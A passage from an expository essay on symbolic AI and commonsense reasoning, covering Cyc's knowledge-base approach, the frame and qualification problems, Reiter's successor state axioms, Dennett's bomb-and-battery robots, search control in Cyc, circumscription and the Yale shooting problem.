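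A car that looks for the reason behind everything unusual will also spend time on irrelevant things, such as a squirrel with a thimble. It therefore needs rules about what to ignore, and then a way to tell which of those rules applies to the squirrel, which may require further rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that this chain would always end in something the system already knew. That would stop it from going on forever, but the system would still have to find the right piece of knowledge. By their count, a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. They put off the problem of finding the useful inferences because they expected its true nature to become clear only in a very large knowledge base.

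Cyc's later history partly supports both sides. Many of its reasoning modules use familiar techniques, which fits the claim that no unknown control structure is necessary. But its developers kept having to write new modules, and the general theorem prover helped so little that they turned it off. Brachman and Levesque agree that the modules help Cyc reach new conclusions, but they think the system lacks a way to use those conclusions for purposes of its own.

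Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle covers methods and heuristics as well as facts, while Brachman and Levesque mostly mean facts and rules about the world. The broader definition makes the claim that knowledge is enough easier to defend but harder to test, because whenever Cyc failed, someone could say that it lacked the knowledge of how to use its knowledge. The claim is worth testing only if its proponents specify the evaluator in advance and leave it unchanged while people add assertions.

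Brachman and Levesque make similar criticisms of systems that are less like a list of facts. They think Minsky came closer with frames, which are descriptions of typical situations with blanks for the details. A frame for a traffic light might include how long the light usually stays red, and refer to another frame for broken signals if it stays red longer. Roger Schank's scripts do something similar for familiar sequences of events, such as ordering, eating and paying at a restaurant. These structures suggest what to look at next, which ordinary assertions don't. But an agent also has to decide when to consult a frame, how to combine it with others and when to give up and try something else. Brachman and Levesque call qualitative reasoning "commonsense reasoning in the small, but not commonsensical thinking in the large" for the same reason.

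Brachman and Levesque show that a store of assertions doesn't have common sense if a person has to decide how to use it, but they leave open whether the same assertions would be useful inside an agent with goals and a memory. To find out, researchers could build two identical agents, give only one a knowledge base like Cyc's, and put both in situations nobody had prepared them for. If the one with the knowledge base did much better, the earlier systems would mainly have lacked an agent to use the knowledge. If it did no better, the problem would be more fundamental, perhaps that the knowledge was divided into separate statements. Brachman and Levesque cite no such experiment. They base their conclusion on decades of work without a successful system, which is consistent with either explanation.

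### Rare cases and shared knowledge

Someone who rejects the fragment argument could still doubt that people will ever write down enough knowledge. This coverage objection would apply even to a knowledge base inside a perfectly designed agent.

Davis and Marcus base their argument on what statisticians call a long tail. In many areas, a few kinds of cases are very common, while a vast number of others are each very rare but together make up a large share of the total. Among three-word phrases, for example, "of the year" appears constantly in English, but in June 2015 Google found no instances of "moldy blueberry soda" or "gymnasts writing novels", though any reader understands both immediately. Such phrases also turn up in ordinary writing. A single book review contained at least eight that Google found nowhere else, not counting those with names in them.

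Suppose there are a billion kinds of everyday situation, and the second most common kind occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A knowledge base that covers the thousand most common kinds would then be prepared for about 35 percent of the situations that arise. Covering a million kinds would raise that to about 68 percent, and reaching 95 percent would require covering roughly 345 million. The real numbers are unknown, but a long tail of rare situations like this would explain a pattern that Davis and Marcus see throughout AI, in which a project quickly reaches a mediocre level and then improves more and more slowly.

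The calculation assumes that each kind of situation needs its own preparation. Cyc's developers tried to avoid that need by writing general rules. A robot waiter doesn't need to be told about cockroaches if it can work out that people don't want to drink from a dirty glass, and Davis and Marcus agree that an intelligent robot would probably infer this when it needed to. They presented the long tail in common sense as a conjecture. The long tail is a much stronger objection to a collection of separate facts, such as ConceptNet, than to a system that can combine general rules.

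It is difficult to decide how general a rule should be. If you stick a pin into a carrot, you make a hole in the carrot, not in the pin. A reasonable generalization is that pushing a sharp object into something makes a hole in that thing. This also covers a nail in a board and a staple in a sheet of paper. It is less clear that "hole" is the right word for what a spade makes in the ground, and a pin in a glass of water makes a hole that fills immediately. A narrow rule about vegetables would avoid these mistakes, but then someone would have to write separate rules for wood and paper. Davis and Marcus knew of no general solution.

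The long tail also makes such projects hard to sustain. If most of the benefit comes only once a system can handle rare cases, a system with a fifth of the necessary knowledge may be worth very little to a customer. Software companies prefer projects that pay off at every stage, and Cycorp survived on narrower uses that brought in money. Unlike Brachman and Levesque's explanation, this one allows that a complete knowledge base might work but gives reasons why nobody has completed one.

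The goal of completing a commonsense knowledge base also assumes that nearly everyone shares one body of knowledge, which Lenat and Feigenbaum called "consensus reality". Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania tried to measure it in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 claims that might count as common sense and had 2,046 people rate them by saying whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most other people would. A claim scored highly if people agreed about it and knew they agreed.

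Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world came closest to being common sense in this way. However, Whiting and Watts found that only a small fraction of people agreed with one another on more than a small fraction of the claims. Age and gender made little difference to how closely a person's views matched everyone else's, but people who were good at reading others' emotions tended to match more closely.

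The shared knowledge that Cyc's developers were trying to collect could still exist. The claims included proverbs and political messages, which people often disagree about, but few would dispute that you have to be awake to eat. The results suggest that Hayes chose the most promising area when he started with the physical world. A robot waiter could use much the same knowledge about broken glasses at any party, but it might need different knowledge about each guest to judge whether they would find it rude to have their wine taken away.

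## Why it is hard to find the relevant facts in time

A robot waiter with all of this shared knowledge would still have to find the part it needs while the guest is waiting. Bar-Hillel raised this problem in 1958, when he asked how the advice taker would choose its premises from the countless millions in memory. A much narrower version appeared in 1969, the problem of how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged.

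### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove in logic that someone who looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it will get to talk to the friend. The proof failed because their premises didn't rule out that the caller's telephone had disappeared while he was looking up the number. They had to add a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after consulting a phone book. They called the general difficulty the frame problem, which is unrelated to Minsky's frames.

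The number of such statements grows quickly. Suppose a robot can do five things to a drinking glass, and we track four of the glass's properties.

| Action | Held | Broken | Color | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | changes | same | same | same |
| Drop | changes | changes | same | same |
| Repair | same | changes | same | same |
| Paint | same | same | changes | same |
| Carry to another room | same | same | same | changes |

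To describe this world in classical logic, we have to write down the six changes and a "frame axiom" for each of the 14 entries marked "same". For example, we need an axiom that painting a glass doesn't break it. Without that axiom, the inference engine can't rule out that painting breaks the glass. Dropping needs a few more axioms, because it breaks only fragile things and leaves the other glasses intact.

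The number of frame axioms is roughly the number of actions times the number of properties. In *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) double this figure, because a property that is either true or false needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. They list the election of a new prime minister of Canada among the many events that don't change an object's color. If each of 1,000 actions changes five of 1,000 properties, there are 5,000 changes to describe and 995,000 cases in which an action leaves a property unchanged.

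It would be much easier to state once that things stay as they are unless something changes them. But this is a default rule, and early attempts to formalize it allowed unintended conclusions, most famously in the Yale shooting problem, a puzzle about a loaded gun.

In 1991 the computer scientist Ray Reiter published a solution that works in ordinary logic, without defaults. For each property, someone writes a single "successor state axiom" that covers every way the property can become true and every way it can stop being true. Brachman and Levesque's example is the axiom for being broken, in a world where bombs can also explode. If we leave out which robot is acting, it looks like this:

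```
Broken(x, result(a,s)) ↔
     (Fragile(x) ∧ a = drop(x))
  ∨  ∃b (Near(x,b,s) ∧ a = explode(b))
  ∨  (a ≠ repair(x) ∧ Broken(x,s))
```

Here result(a,s) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*, and *b* is a bomb. In words, an object is broken after an action if and only if at least one of the following holds:

- The action was dropping the object, and the object is fragile.
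- The action was a bomb exploding, and the object was next to the bomb.
- The object was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

If the action is painting, the first two lines are false. That leaves the third, under which the object is broken after the action exactly when it was broken before. The engine can therefore conclude that painting a glass doesn't break it, and by the same reasoning that a Canadian election doesn't either, although the axiom mentions neither.

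The axiom is short because few actions can break or mend anything. Adding the bomb to our small world would have required three new frame axioms, assuming that explosions affect only whether the glass is broken. Reiter's method requires only one more line in one axiom. The larger world would need 1,000 successor state axioms, each mentioning about five actions, instead of 995,000 frame axioms. It would also need an axiom for each action stating when it is possible, and a way to state that actions with different names are different. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that Reiter saw the essential saving as the number of axioms growing with the number of properties, rather than with the number of properties multiplied by the number of actions.

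### The assumptions behind the solution

Reiter's solution depends on the completeness assumption that the axioms cover every cause of each change. If the axiom for Broken omits the fact that boiling water can crack a cold glass, the engine will deduce that the glass survives the boiling water rather than leave the question open. The assumption is reasonable in a factory where engineers control what can happen, but open-world competence requires handling causes that nobody listed.

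The basic version also leaves out indirect effects. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* notes that a general constraint, such as that two blocks can't each be on top of the other, can imply effects that no action's axiom mentions. For example, carrying a tray moves the glasses on it, even if the axiom for carrying covers only the tray. Researchers call this the ramification problem and have partial remedies, such as working out indirect effects in advance and adding them to the axioms.

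Actions must also have definite results and happen one at a time. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a table with a glass of water on it. Lifting either end spills the water, but lifting both ends together doesn't, so the effect of the joint action isn't the sum of the separate effects. Extensions exist for simultaneous actions and for uncertain results. For example, a robot that tries to roll forward one meter, and may stop a little short or long, can treat this as one of many exact movements without knowing which one it made.

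Davis and Marcus counted reasoning about action among the field's successes, at least for a single actor with perfect knowledge of the situation. They thought connecting descriptions of the same activity at different levels was still largely unsolved. For example, someone slicing a zucchini may also be cooking dinner and trying to impress a partner's parents, and a cut finger affects all three projects differently.

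The solution also depends on which properties the ontology contains. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with the "fridgeon", an example Murray Shanahan recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on, so switching it off changes a property of every particle. Logic can easily represent this, but the example shows that "most actions leave most things unchanged" is true only if we have chosen sensible properties. This is hardly a practical problem for Cyc, since the people who write its ontology have no reason to include fridgeons.

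A compact description of change can still be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the problem of representation but treats inference as an additional problem. To find out whether one glass is broken after 20 actions, an inference engine can work backward through the axiom for Broken, one action at a time. But to keep 1,000 properties up to date, a robot would have to apply 1,000 axioms after every action, even though nearly all the properties would be unchanged.

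Most programs avoid this with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the few facts that an action is supposed to change and leave the others alone. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it updates its records of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains, but doesn't check the date or the color of the teapot. This is fast, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's records still place the spoon in the cupboard.

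### The robot, the battery and the bomb

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how anyone can tell what is relevant without examining everything. Dennett (1984) introduced this question in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information but fails to work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

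The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The bomb goes off just after it starts to prove that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

The designers' third robot, R2D1, has a method for labeling implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

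R1 failed because it considered only the effect it wanted. It had the facts it needed, and probably the rules too, since any robot that expects a battery to move with a wagon could expect the same of a bomb. R1D1 would eventually have derived the implication about the bomb, but it worked through the implications in no useful order. R2D1 could recognize which implications didn't matter, but it had to derive each one before labeling it, so the labels saved no time. The designers needed a robot that would avoid deriving most of the implications at all.

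Minsky had made a similar criticism of logic, which Dennett quotes. Axioms permit new conclusions but never forbid any, so adding axioms about relevance leaves all the unwanted conclusions in place and adds more about their irrelevance. Lenat and Feigenbaum's proposal avoids this problem, at least in principle, because their evaluator would use knowledge about strategy to choose each step before taking it. But choosing also takes time, and the evaluator would have to do it quickly at every step.

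A robot can examine everything if its world is bare enough. Dennett mentions that an early version of Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, could go through all its frame axioms because its surroundings contained so little to keep track of. The sleeping dog strategy can handle larger worlds but can repeat R1's mistake. If the program assumes that carrying a plate to the table changes only the plate's location, it will still list the turkey on the plate as being in the kitchen. A programmer can fix this case by adding a rule about things on plates, but will have to add another rule when the next such case turns up.

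Better knowledge of the world would not have saved Dennett's robot R1D1. Dennett imagines giving it the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It would then have a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the moving wagon, but it would still have to find that figure among those for irrelevant facts, such as the noise of the wheels and the absence of live elephants. Dennett wrote that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless its design lets it find the right knowledge at the right time.

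### Fodor's argument

Dennett thought the problem was deep but left open whether it could be solved, while Fodor thought it was a fundamental barrier to explaining central human thought as computation.

Relevance depends on the situation. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is exposed. We could write rules about what matters for each task, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress. To apply the rules, the robot must recognize what kind of situation it is in. To do that, it has to pick out the relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on some broader situation.

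Fodor added that there is no predetermined limit to what might be relevant. For the grocery car at the red light, the date is usually irrelevant. It matters on the Fourth of July only because there are parades that day, parades close streets, and this street might be on the route. If the car has no information about parades, or believes that the town canceled this year's, the date no longer suggests an explanation for the red light. So whether one belief is relevant depends on other beliefs, which may be about anything. Fodor compared this to science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field.

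If Fodor is right, a program can miss the belief it needs if it searches only a small set of related beliefs, but it will take too long if it searches all of them. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking."

The argument is convincing about boundaries set in advance, but less convincing about whether a program must look through everything. Shanahan points out that a web search engine can use its index to find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", out of several billion, in a fraction of a second. But he adds that having an index doesn't explain how anyone would work out that they should look up those two words. At the traffic light, the sound of a marching band could be the search term, and an index would lead from bands to parades to closed streets. Before the band is within earshot, the car would have to work out without that cue that it should check the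 date.

### Replies to Fodor

Shanahan considers the technical frame problem more or less solved, and Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) describes the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to it. Reiter's axioms are good enough at representing what stays the same, so an inability to do this doesn't explain why logic-based AI failed. But the axioms don't help Dennett's robot R2D1 find the relevant facts in time.

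Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that finding relevant facts does not require a central process to judge relevance. In their proposal, many specialist processes run in parallel, and each responds to situations where it can contribute. They compete for access to a shared workspace, which holds one thing at a time and makes it available to all the others. In a car, for example, a process that handles sounds might recognize a march and put "parade" into the workspace. The process that plans routes could then respond, although it has no information about music.

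Cyc's modules also signal when they might be able to help with a question, so part of this idea has been in use for decades. But each specialist needs some test for whether it has anything to contribute, and Fodor could ask how a simple test can be right if relevance depends on everything else. The shared workspace reduces this problem, because a process can react to what others have just found as well as to the original situation. The general argument can't settle whether that is enough, because it depends on how good the tests are.

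Other critics of Fodor accept that a program has to use rough rules about where to look, and that these will sometimes fail. Human reasoning also has limited time and memory, and an analysis of rationality can take these limits into account. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how to draw the boundary between facts to consider and facts to ignore, which was the original question. This is a fair reply about how the mind works, but an engineer can try several boundaries and keep whichever works best.

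People also aren't perfect at finding what is relevant. Novice chess players lose a queen even when they have all the information they need to foresee it. Dennett describes people who plan carefully how to get a piano upstairs, then run into an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that people rarely paint themselves into corners partly because they remember stories about fools who did, and partly because they keep checking how things are going. This considerably lowers the standard a robot has to meet, since one that checked its progress could notice the bomb behind it in the corridor. But Dennett says it would still have to recall the right story at the right moment.

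### How added knowledge can slow a search

An inference engine searching a large knowledge base often works backward from a question. It finds the rules that could answer the question, then treats the conditions of those rules as new questions. If *b* rules fit each question on average (the branching factor) and the answer lies *d* rules away (the depth), an exhaustive search takes about *b* to the power *d* steps, including those that don't lead to the answer.

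The table shows what this means for an imaginary engine that takes 10,000 steps per second.

| Knowledge base | Branching factor | Depth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 100 seconds |
| Twice as many rules fit each question | 20 | 6 | 64,000,000 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| The same, with a rule that shortens the path | 20 | 3 | 8,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| The same as the second row, but the engine tries only the best three rules | 3 | 6 | 729 | 0.07 seconds |

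In the second row the question and its answer are the same as before, but the search takes 64 times as long. In the third row the added knowledge makes the search faster, because a well-chosen general rule can replace several steps. So added knowledge slows a search when it creates more possibilities to explore, and speeds it up when it shortens the path or eliminates possibilities, as the specialists' rules did in Dendral. The last row assumes that the right rule is always among the three that the engine tries. If it isn't, the search ends quickly but without an answer.

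In Cyc, adding rules about one subject sometimes increases the branching factor for questions about another, though it need not. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) describes a query for the smaller events that make up a birthday party. The engine tried a rule about molecules absorbing light, because the rule's conclusion used the same relation between an event and its parts. The restrictions on what that relation can connect didn't exclude the rule, since they only required a kind of situation, and a birthday party is one.

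At the time, Cyc had 21.7 million assertions, including nearly 100,000 rules that combine two relations to derive a third. Sharma and colleagues tried two ways to learn which paths were worth following.

The first method recorded the kinds of things each rule had worked for. One rule about locations had succeeded with the University of Minnesota, which is in Minneapolis and therefore in Minnesota, and with a stadium in Anaheim, California. From 1,900 such cases, a program learned that the rule works for geographical regions. When someone later asked what was inside a particular leaf cell, the engine put that rule near the end of its list. The rule stayed on the list, so the engine could still try it if nothing else worked.

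The second method estimated how many answers a partly finished line of reasoning would lead to. Sharma and colleagues ran thousands of stored questions, collected 2.5 million examples of partial searches, and fitted a statistical model to features like the number of rules the engine had already tried. Some of the most useful features came from following a random path a little further to see how quickly it branched. These features took a lot of computation, but they were necessary because the size of the search beyond a step couldn't be predicted from the step's immediate surroundings.

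They tested both methods together on questions that Cyc could not answer by simple lookup, with a limit of five minutes each.

| Subject | Questions | Answered before | Answered after | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

Cyc became about 14 times as fast on average. In the last group, it had been failing on almost three quarters of the questions, although it evidently had the knowledge needed for most of them. This is strong evidence that some failures that looked like missing knowledge were failures to find it in time. It also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Fodor, since a fairly simple statistical model learned to distinguish promising paths from hopeless ones.

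The improved system still averaged 14 seconds per question in that group, down from about three and a half minutes. A hospital researcher can wait 14 seconds for an answer, but a robot with a bomb on its wagon might not be able to. Cycorp kept working on the problem, and its *Publications* lists five other papers from 2007 to 2019 on guiding or narrowing the search, the last of them 35 years after the project began.

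Learning from past searches also favors questions that resemble earlier ones. Cyc's engineers and programmers had written the test questions for various projects. A rule that has only worked for cities will get a low priority everywhere else, which is usually right but would delay finding an unusual connection, such as between the date and the traffic light. Every test also started with a question somebody had already asked, so R1 could have used both methods and still lost its battery, because it never checked what else was on the wagon.

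## Why everyday rules have exceptions that cannot be listed

Finding the right rule in time doesn't help if the rule fails on that occasion. Turning the key normally starts a car, but not if the battery is dead, the tank is empty or, in an example usually credited to McCarthy, somebody has stuffed a potato into the tailpipe. We could add each of these to the rule as a condition, but somebody could always think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

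McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The puzzle doesn't include how boats work, so a program needs its own rule, perhaps that people who get into a boat and propel it to the far bank will then be on the far bank. This rule is false if a rowboat leaks or has no oars. If we add those conditions, a critic can demand another, such as that no hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

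Even if someone could write a complete list of exceptions, it would be of little use, because a program would have to rule out every one before applying the rule. McCarthy wanted a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, together with a way to conclude that nothing does. That conclusion is a guess, so the program must be able to withdraw it if new information shows that the boat leaks.

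### Keeping abnormality to a minimum

McCarthy's method for making such guesses is circumscription. *Circumscription* describes it as formalizing people's frequent jump to the conclusion that the only things with a certain property are the ones they can show to have it. If the known facts don't imply that there is an obstacle, we assume that there isn't one.

Minsky had challenged supporters of logic to express the facts about which birds can fly. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, took up the challenge with a predicate "ab", for "abnormal". Here is a simplified version of the axioms, with a bird named Pip:

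```
1. bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(asBird(x)) → flies(x)
2. penguin(x) → bird(x)
3. penguin(x) → ab(asBird(x))
4. penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(asPenguin(x)) → ¬flies(x)
5. bird(Pip)
```

Axiom 1 is the default rule that a bird flies unless it is abnormal as a flying bird. Axiom 3 blocks this rule for penguins. Axiom 4 adds a second default, that penguins don't fly, while allowing for a very odd penguin that does. The terms asBird(x) and asPenguin(x) stand for different aspects of the same animal, so a bird can be abnormal in one way and normal in others, like a penguin that can't fly but has feathers.

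Ordinary logic can't derive that Pip flies, because it can't prove that Pip is normal. Circumscription supplies the missing step with one more formula. If A stands for all the axioms joined together, the formula is:

```
A(ab, flies, penguin) ∧
∀ab′ ∀flies′ ∀penguin′
  [ A(ab′, flies′, penguin′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z))
    → ∀z (ab(z) ↔ ab′(z)) ]
```

The primed symbols ab′, flies′ and penguin′ represent a different choice of what is abnormal, what flies and what is a penguin. The formula rules out any such choice that satisfies the axioms with only some of the current abnormalities and no new ones, so nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it.

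When we know only that Pip is a bird, the reasoning goes like this:

1. All five axioms can hold with nothing abnormal, as long as there are no penguins.
2. The formula therefore excludes every alternative in which something is abnormal.
3. Pip is a bird and isn't abnormal, so by axiom 1 Pip flies.

Now we learn that Pip is a penguin, and add penguin(Pip) as a sixth axiom:

1. By axiom 3, Pip is abnormal as a flying bird, so axiom 1 no longer applies.
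2. Nothing requires Pip to be abnormal as a penguin, so the formula makes Pip a normal one.
3. By axiom 4, Pip doesn't fly.

We didn't delete anything or edit a rule. One extra fact was enough to reverse the conclusion.

### Where circumscription breaks

While the engine had no information about penguins, it also concluded that none existed, since any penguin would have been abnormal. McCarthy listed a similar result about ostriches among the method's unwanted conclusions. Treating the set of penguins as fixed prevents this, but then the engine can't conclude that Pip flies, only that Pip flies if Pip isn't a penguin. So a person has to decide what the minimization may change. McCarthy suggested storing these decisions in a separate "policy" database, and admitted that this was somewhat unsatisfactory.

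Without axiom 3, Pip could be either an abnormal bird that doesn't fly or an abnormal penguin that does. Each case has one abnormality, so the engine can't conclude whether Pip flies. People would let the rule about penguins override the rule about birds because it is more specific, but this form of circumscription doesn't rank rules by specificity. The author therefore has to write a cancelling axiom like axiom 3 for each kind of exception.

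Default logic, a rival method that Reiter published in 1980, has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a keyboard on which pressing "a" normally types an "a", but pressing it while holding Alt moves the cursor. If we enter both rules as simple defaults, the logic allows either result when somebody presses Alt and "a" together. Cyc's rule that a more specific argument beats a more general one is meant for such cases.

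Sometimes it is right to leave a question undecided. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. With circumscription, we can conclude only that he was unusual for a Quaker or for a Republican, which leaves open whether he was a pacifist. That is reasonable if we know nothing else about him.

But McCarthy also found a case where the method doesn't give the answer people would. Things in general don't fly, canaries normally do, and Tweety is a canary. Tweety could be an unusual thing because it flies or an unusual canary because it doesn't, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them. McCarthy had hoped that minimizing abnormality would be enough to express commonsense knowledge, but this example persuaded him that it probably wasn't. Giving some abnormalities priority over others produces the right answer,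 that Tweety flies, but he had no general way to set the priorities.

McCarthy objected to handling exceptions with probabilities because the numbers are often unavailable and calculating with them normally requires a list of all the possibilities, which brings back the original problem. For example, nobody can assign a probability to a potato in the tailpipe before thinking of it. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilistic programs were clearly preferable in many applications by the end of the 1980s. Defaults are also only one kind of guess that people make. Davis and Marcus add reasoning from similar cases, from unreliable data and from missing information, and in 2015 they considered the problem of combining all of these unsolved.

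### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy had also proposed circumscription as a solution to the frame problem, with a default rule that facts stay true from one moment to the next. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a story with a gun. They needed only four axioms:

- A person is alive at the start.
- Loading the gun makes it loaded.
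- If somebody fires the gun while it is loaded, the person dies, which is abnormal with respect to staying alive.
- A fact that is true before an event is still true afterward, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

Someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at another person. Readers expect that person to die, and we can reach the same conclusion by taking the events in order. Loading the gun doesn't have to affect whether the person is alive, so we assume it doesn't. Waiting doesn't have to affect anything, so we assume the gun stays loaded. The shot then kills the person, which is the only abnormality in the story.

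However, the axioms also let us work backward from the end. If we assume that the shot, like most events, leaves the person alive, then the gun can't have been loaded when the trigger was pulled. But it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. That unloading is the only abnormal event this account requires.

| | Expected outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
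| At the start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | The shot ends a life | The wait unloads the gun |

Each outcome needs its abnormality, so circumscription allows both, and the engine can conclude only that the person ends up alive or dead. Yet only the expected outcome makes sense, because the axioms give waiting no effects. In the unintended outcome, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason except that this makes a different abnormality unnecessary.

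Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic and in a third system that McDermott had helped invent. Changing how the axioms represented time didn't help either. This was a serious setback, because researchers had widely assumed that these logics would handle the frame problem and had rarely checked whether they did.

Yoav Shoham proposed one of several repairs, which was to prefer the outcome in which abnormal things happen as late as possible. This rules out the unintended outcome, in which the gun becomes unloaded before the shot. But Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, we should probably assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Shoham's rule also does badly at explaining the past. If you park your car in the morning and it's gone in the evening, the rule implies that a thief took it just before you came back.

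Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to let an author specify which abnormalities to minimize first. Hanks and McDermott objected that the author's preference for earlier or later abnormalities was then the real theory, reducing the formulas of circumscription to "hopefully harmless decorations".

Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, started from the idea that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it came about. In Baker's version, the axioms guarantee that a situation exists for every combination of facts, including one with a living person and a loaded gun, even if the story never reaches it. Firing the gun in that situation is abnormal whatever happens in the story. If the gun unloads itself during the wait, this adds an abnormality without removing one, so circumscription rules it out.

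Other researchers made causes explicit and minimized changes that had none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why causes matter with the example of starting a car when only the battery can fail. A law states that if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead, the engine runs. In a formal language by Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz, this law correctly predicts that turning the key starts the car. But suppose somebody adds a logically equivalent law, that if the ignition is on and the engine is off, the battery is dead. The language then also allows an outcome in which turning the key kills the battery and the engine stays off. Gelfond and Lifschitz went on to describe a language with an explicit notion of cause.

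Several methods now get the shooting story right, so the problem doesn't show that logic can't handle defaults. Reiter's later solution to the frame problem avoids the difficulty, but only by assuming that somebody has listed everything that can unload a gun. The way researchers discovered the mistake should worry the builders of large knowledge bases, because the researchers had only four axioms and already knew the right answer. Hanks and McDermott warned that in a reasonably large theory it can be very hard to work out what circumscription implies, and that the results may not be what the author intended.

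### Cracking an egg

Breaking an egg into a bowl is an ordinary event, but it is harder to formalize than the shooting. A cook strikes a raw egg on the rim of a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart and lets the contents drop. Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published a formalization of it. The table lists some of the conditions an engine needs to conclude that the egg ends up in the bowl, with a case in which each one fails.

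| Condition | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The shell is thin and brittle | The "egg" is a coconut |
| The rim is hard enough to crack the shell | The bowl is made of paper |
| The blow is neither too weak nor too strong | The cook smashes the egg |
| The cook keeps hold of the egg after the blow | The egg slips |
| The contents are liquid | The egg is hard-boiled |
| Liquid falls when nothing holds it up | The kitchen is on a space station |
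| The bowl is right side up beneath the egg | The bowl is upside down |
| The bowl holds what falls into it | The bowl is already full |

Each condition on a rule about cracking an egg into a bowl needs its own axioms. For example, to apply the condition about the cook's grip, an inference engine needs rules about hands and about what happens to objects that nobody is holding. It also has to assume that the shell stays cracked and the bowl stays put while the cook moves the egg, which is an instance of the frame problem.

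Suppose a knowledge base contains the rule that striking an egg on the rim of a bowl normally cracks the shell. Given a paper bowl, the inference engine will conclude that the shell cracks, when the rim would bend instead. We could add an exception for paper, but we would then need others for cloth and soft clay. A better rule would be that when two things collide, the weaker one gives way. This covers all three materials, as well as a coconut that might break a glass bowl. But to apply this rule, the engine needs information about how strong everything is, and strength can depend on direction. A sheet of paper that bends easily in one direction can resist a push along its edge.

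If the egg is hard-boiled, the engine has to withdraw only part of its conclusion, because the shell still cracks but nothing pours out. A default that eggs are liquid inside, with an exception for boiled ones, gives this result if somebody enters the fact that the egg is boiled. But boiled and raw eggs look the same from outside, so a robot cook might not detect the difference until it had pulled the shell apart and nothing fell out. It would then need to work out what had gone wrong and what to do with the egg, and the rules for cracking a raw egg don't cover either.

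These variations are a good test of whether the author has formalized cracking and pouring in general or only one case in which they succeed. McCarthy wanted formalizations to have "elaboration tolerance", meaning that we can add a new circumstance without rewriting what is already there. The rule about collisions is more elaboration tolerant than the rule about rims, but its author still has to have recognized that strength matters.

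### A melted statue

A false conclusion doesn't always come from a missing exception. Suppose that a knowledge base like Cyc's contains these two assertions:

- Every bronze statue is a piece of bronze.
- A piece of bronze still exists after it melts.

Both seem sound. But if somebody melts down a bronze statue, the engine can apply what is true of pieces of bronze to the statue and conclude that the statue still exists, when only a puddle of metal remains.

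The problem is the word "is" in the first assertion. A statue is made of a piece of bronze, but the two can have different histories. We can fix this by treating them as separate things, much as Cyc's developers separated the text of the pope's decree from the sheet of paper that Luther burned. Adding an exception to the assertion about melting would be a mistake, because the bronze still exists after melting. Putting the assertions in different microtheories would not help either, since both belong to ordinary knowledge about physical objects.

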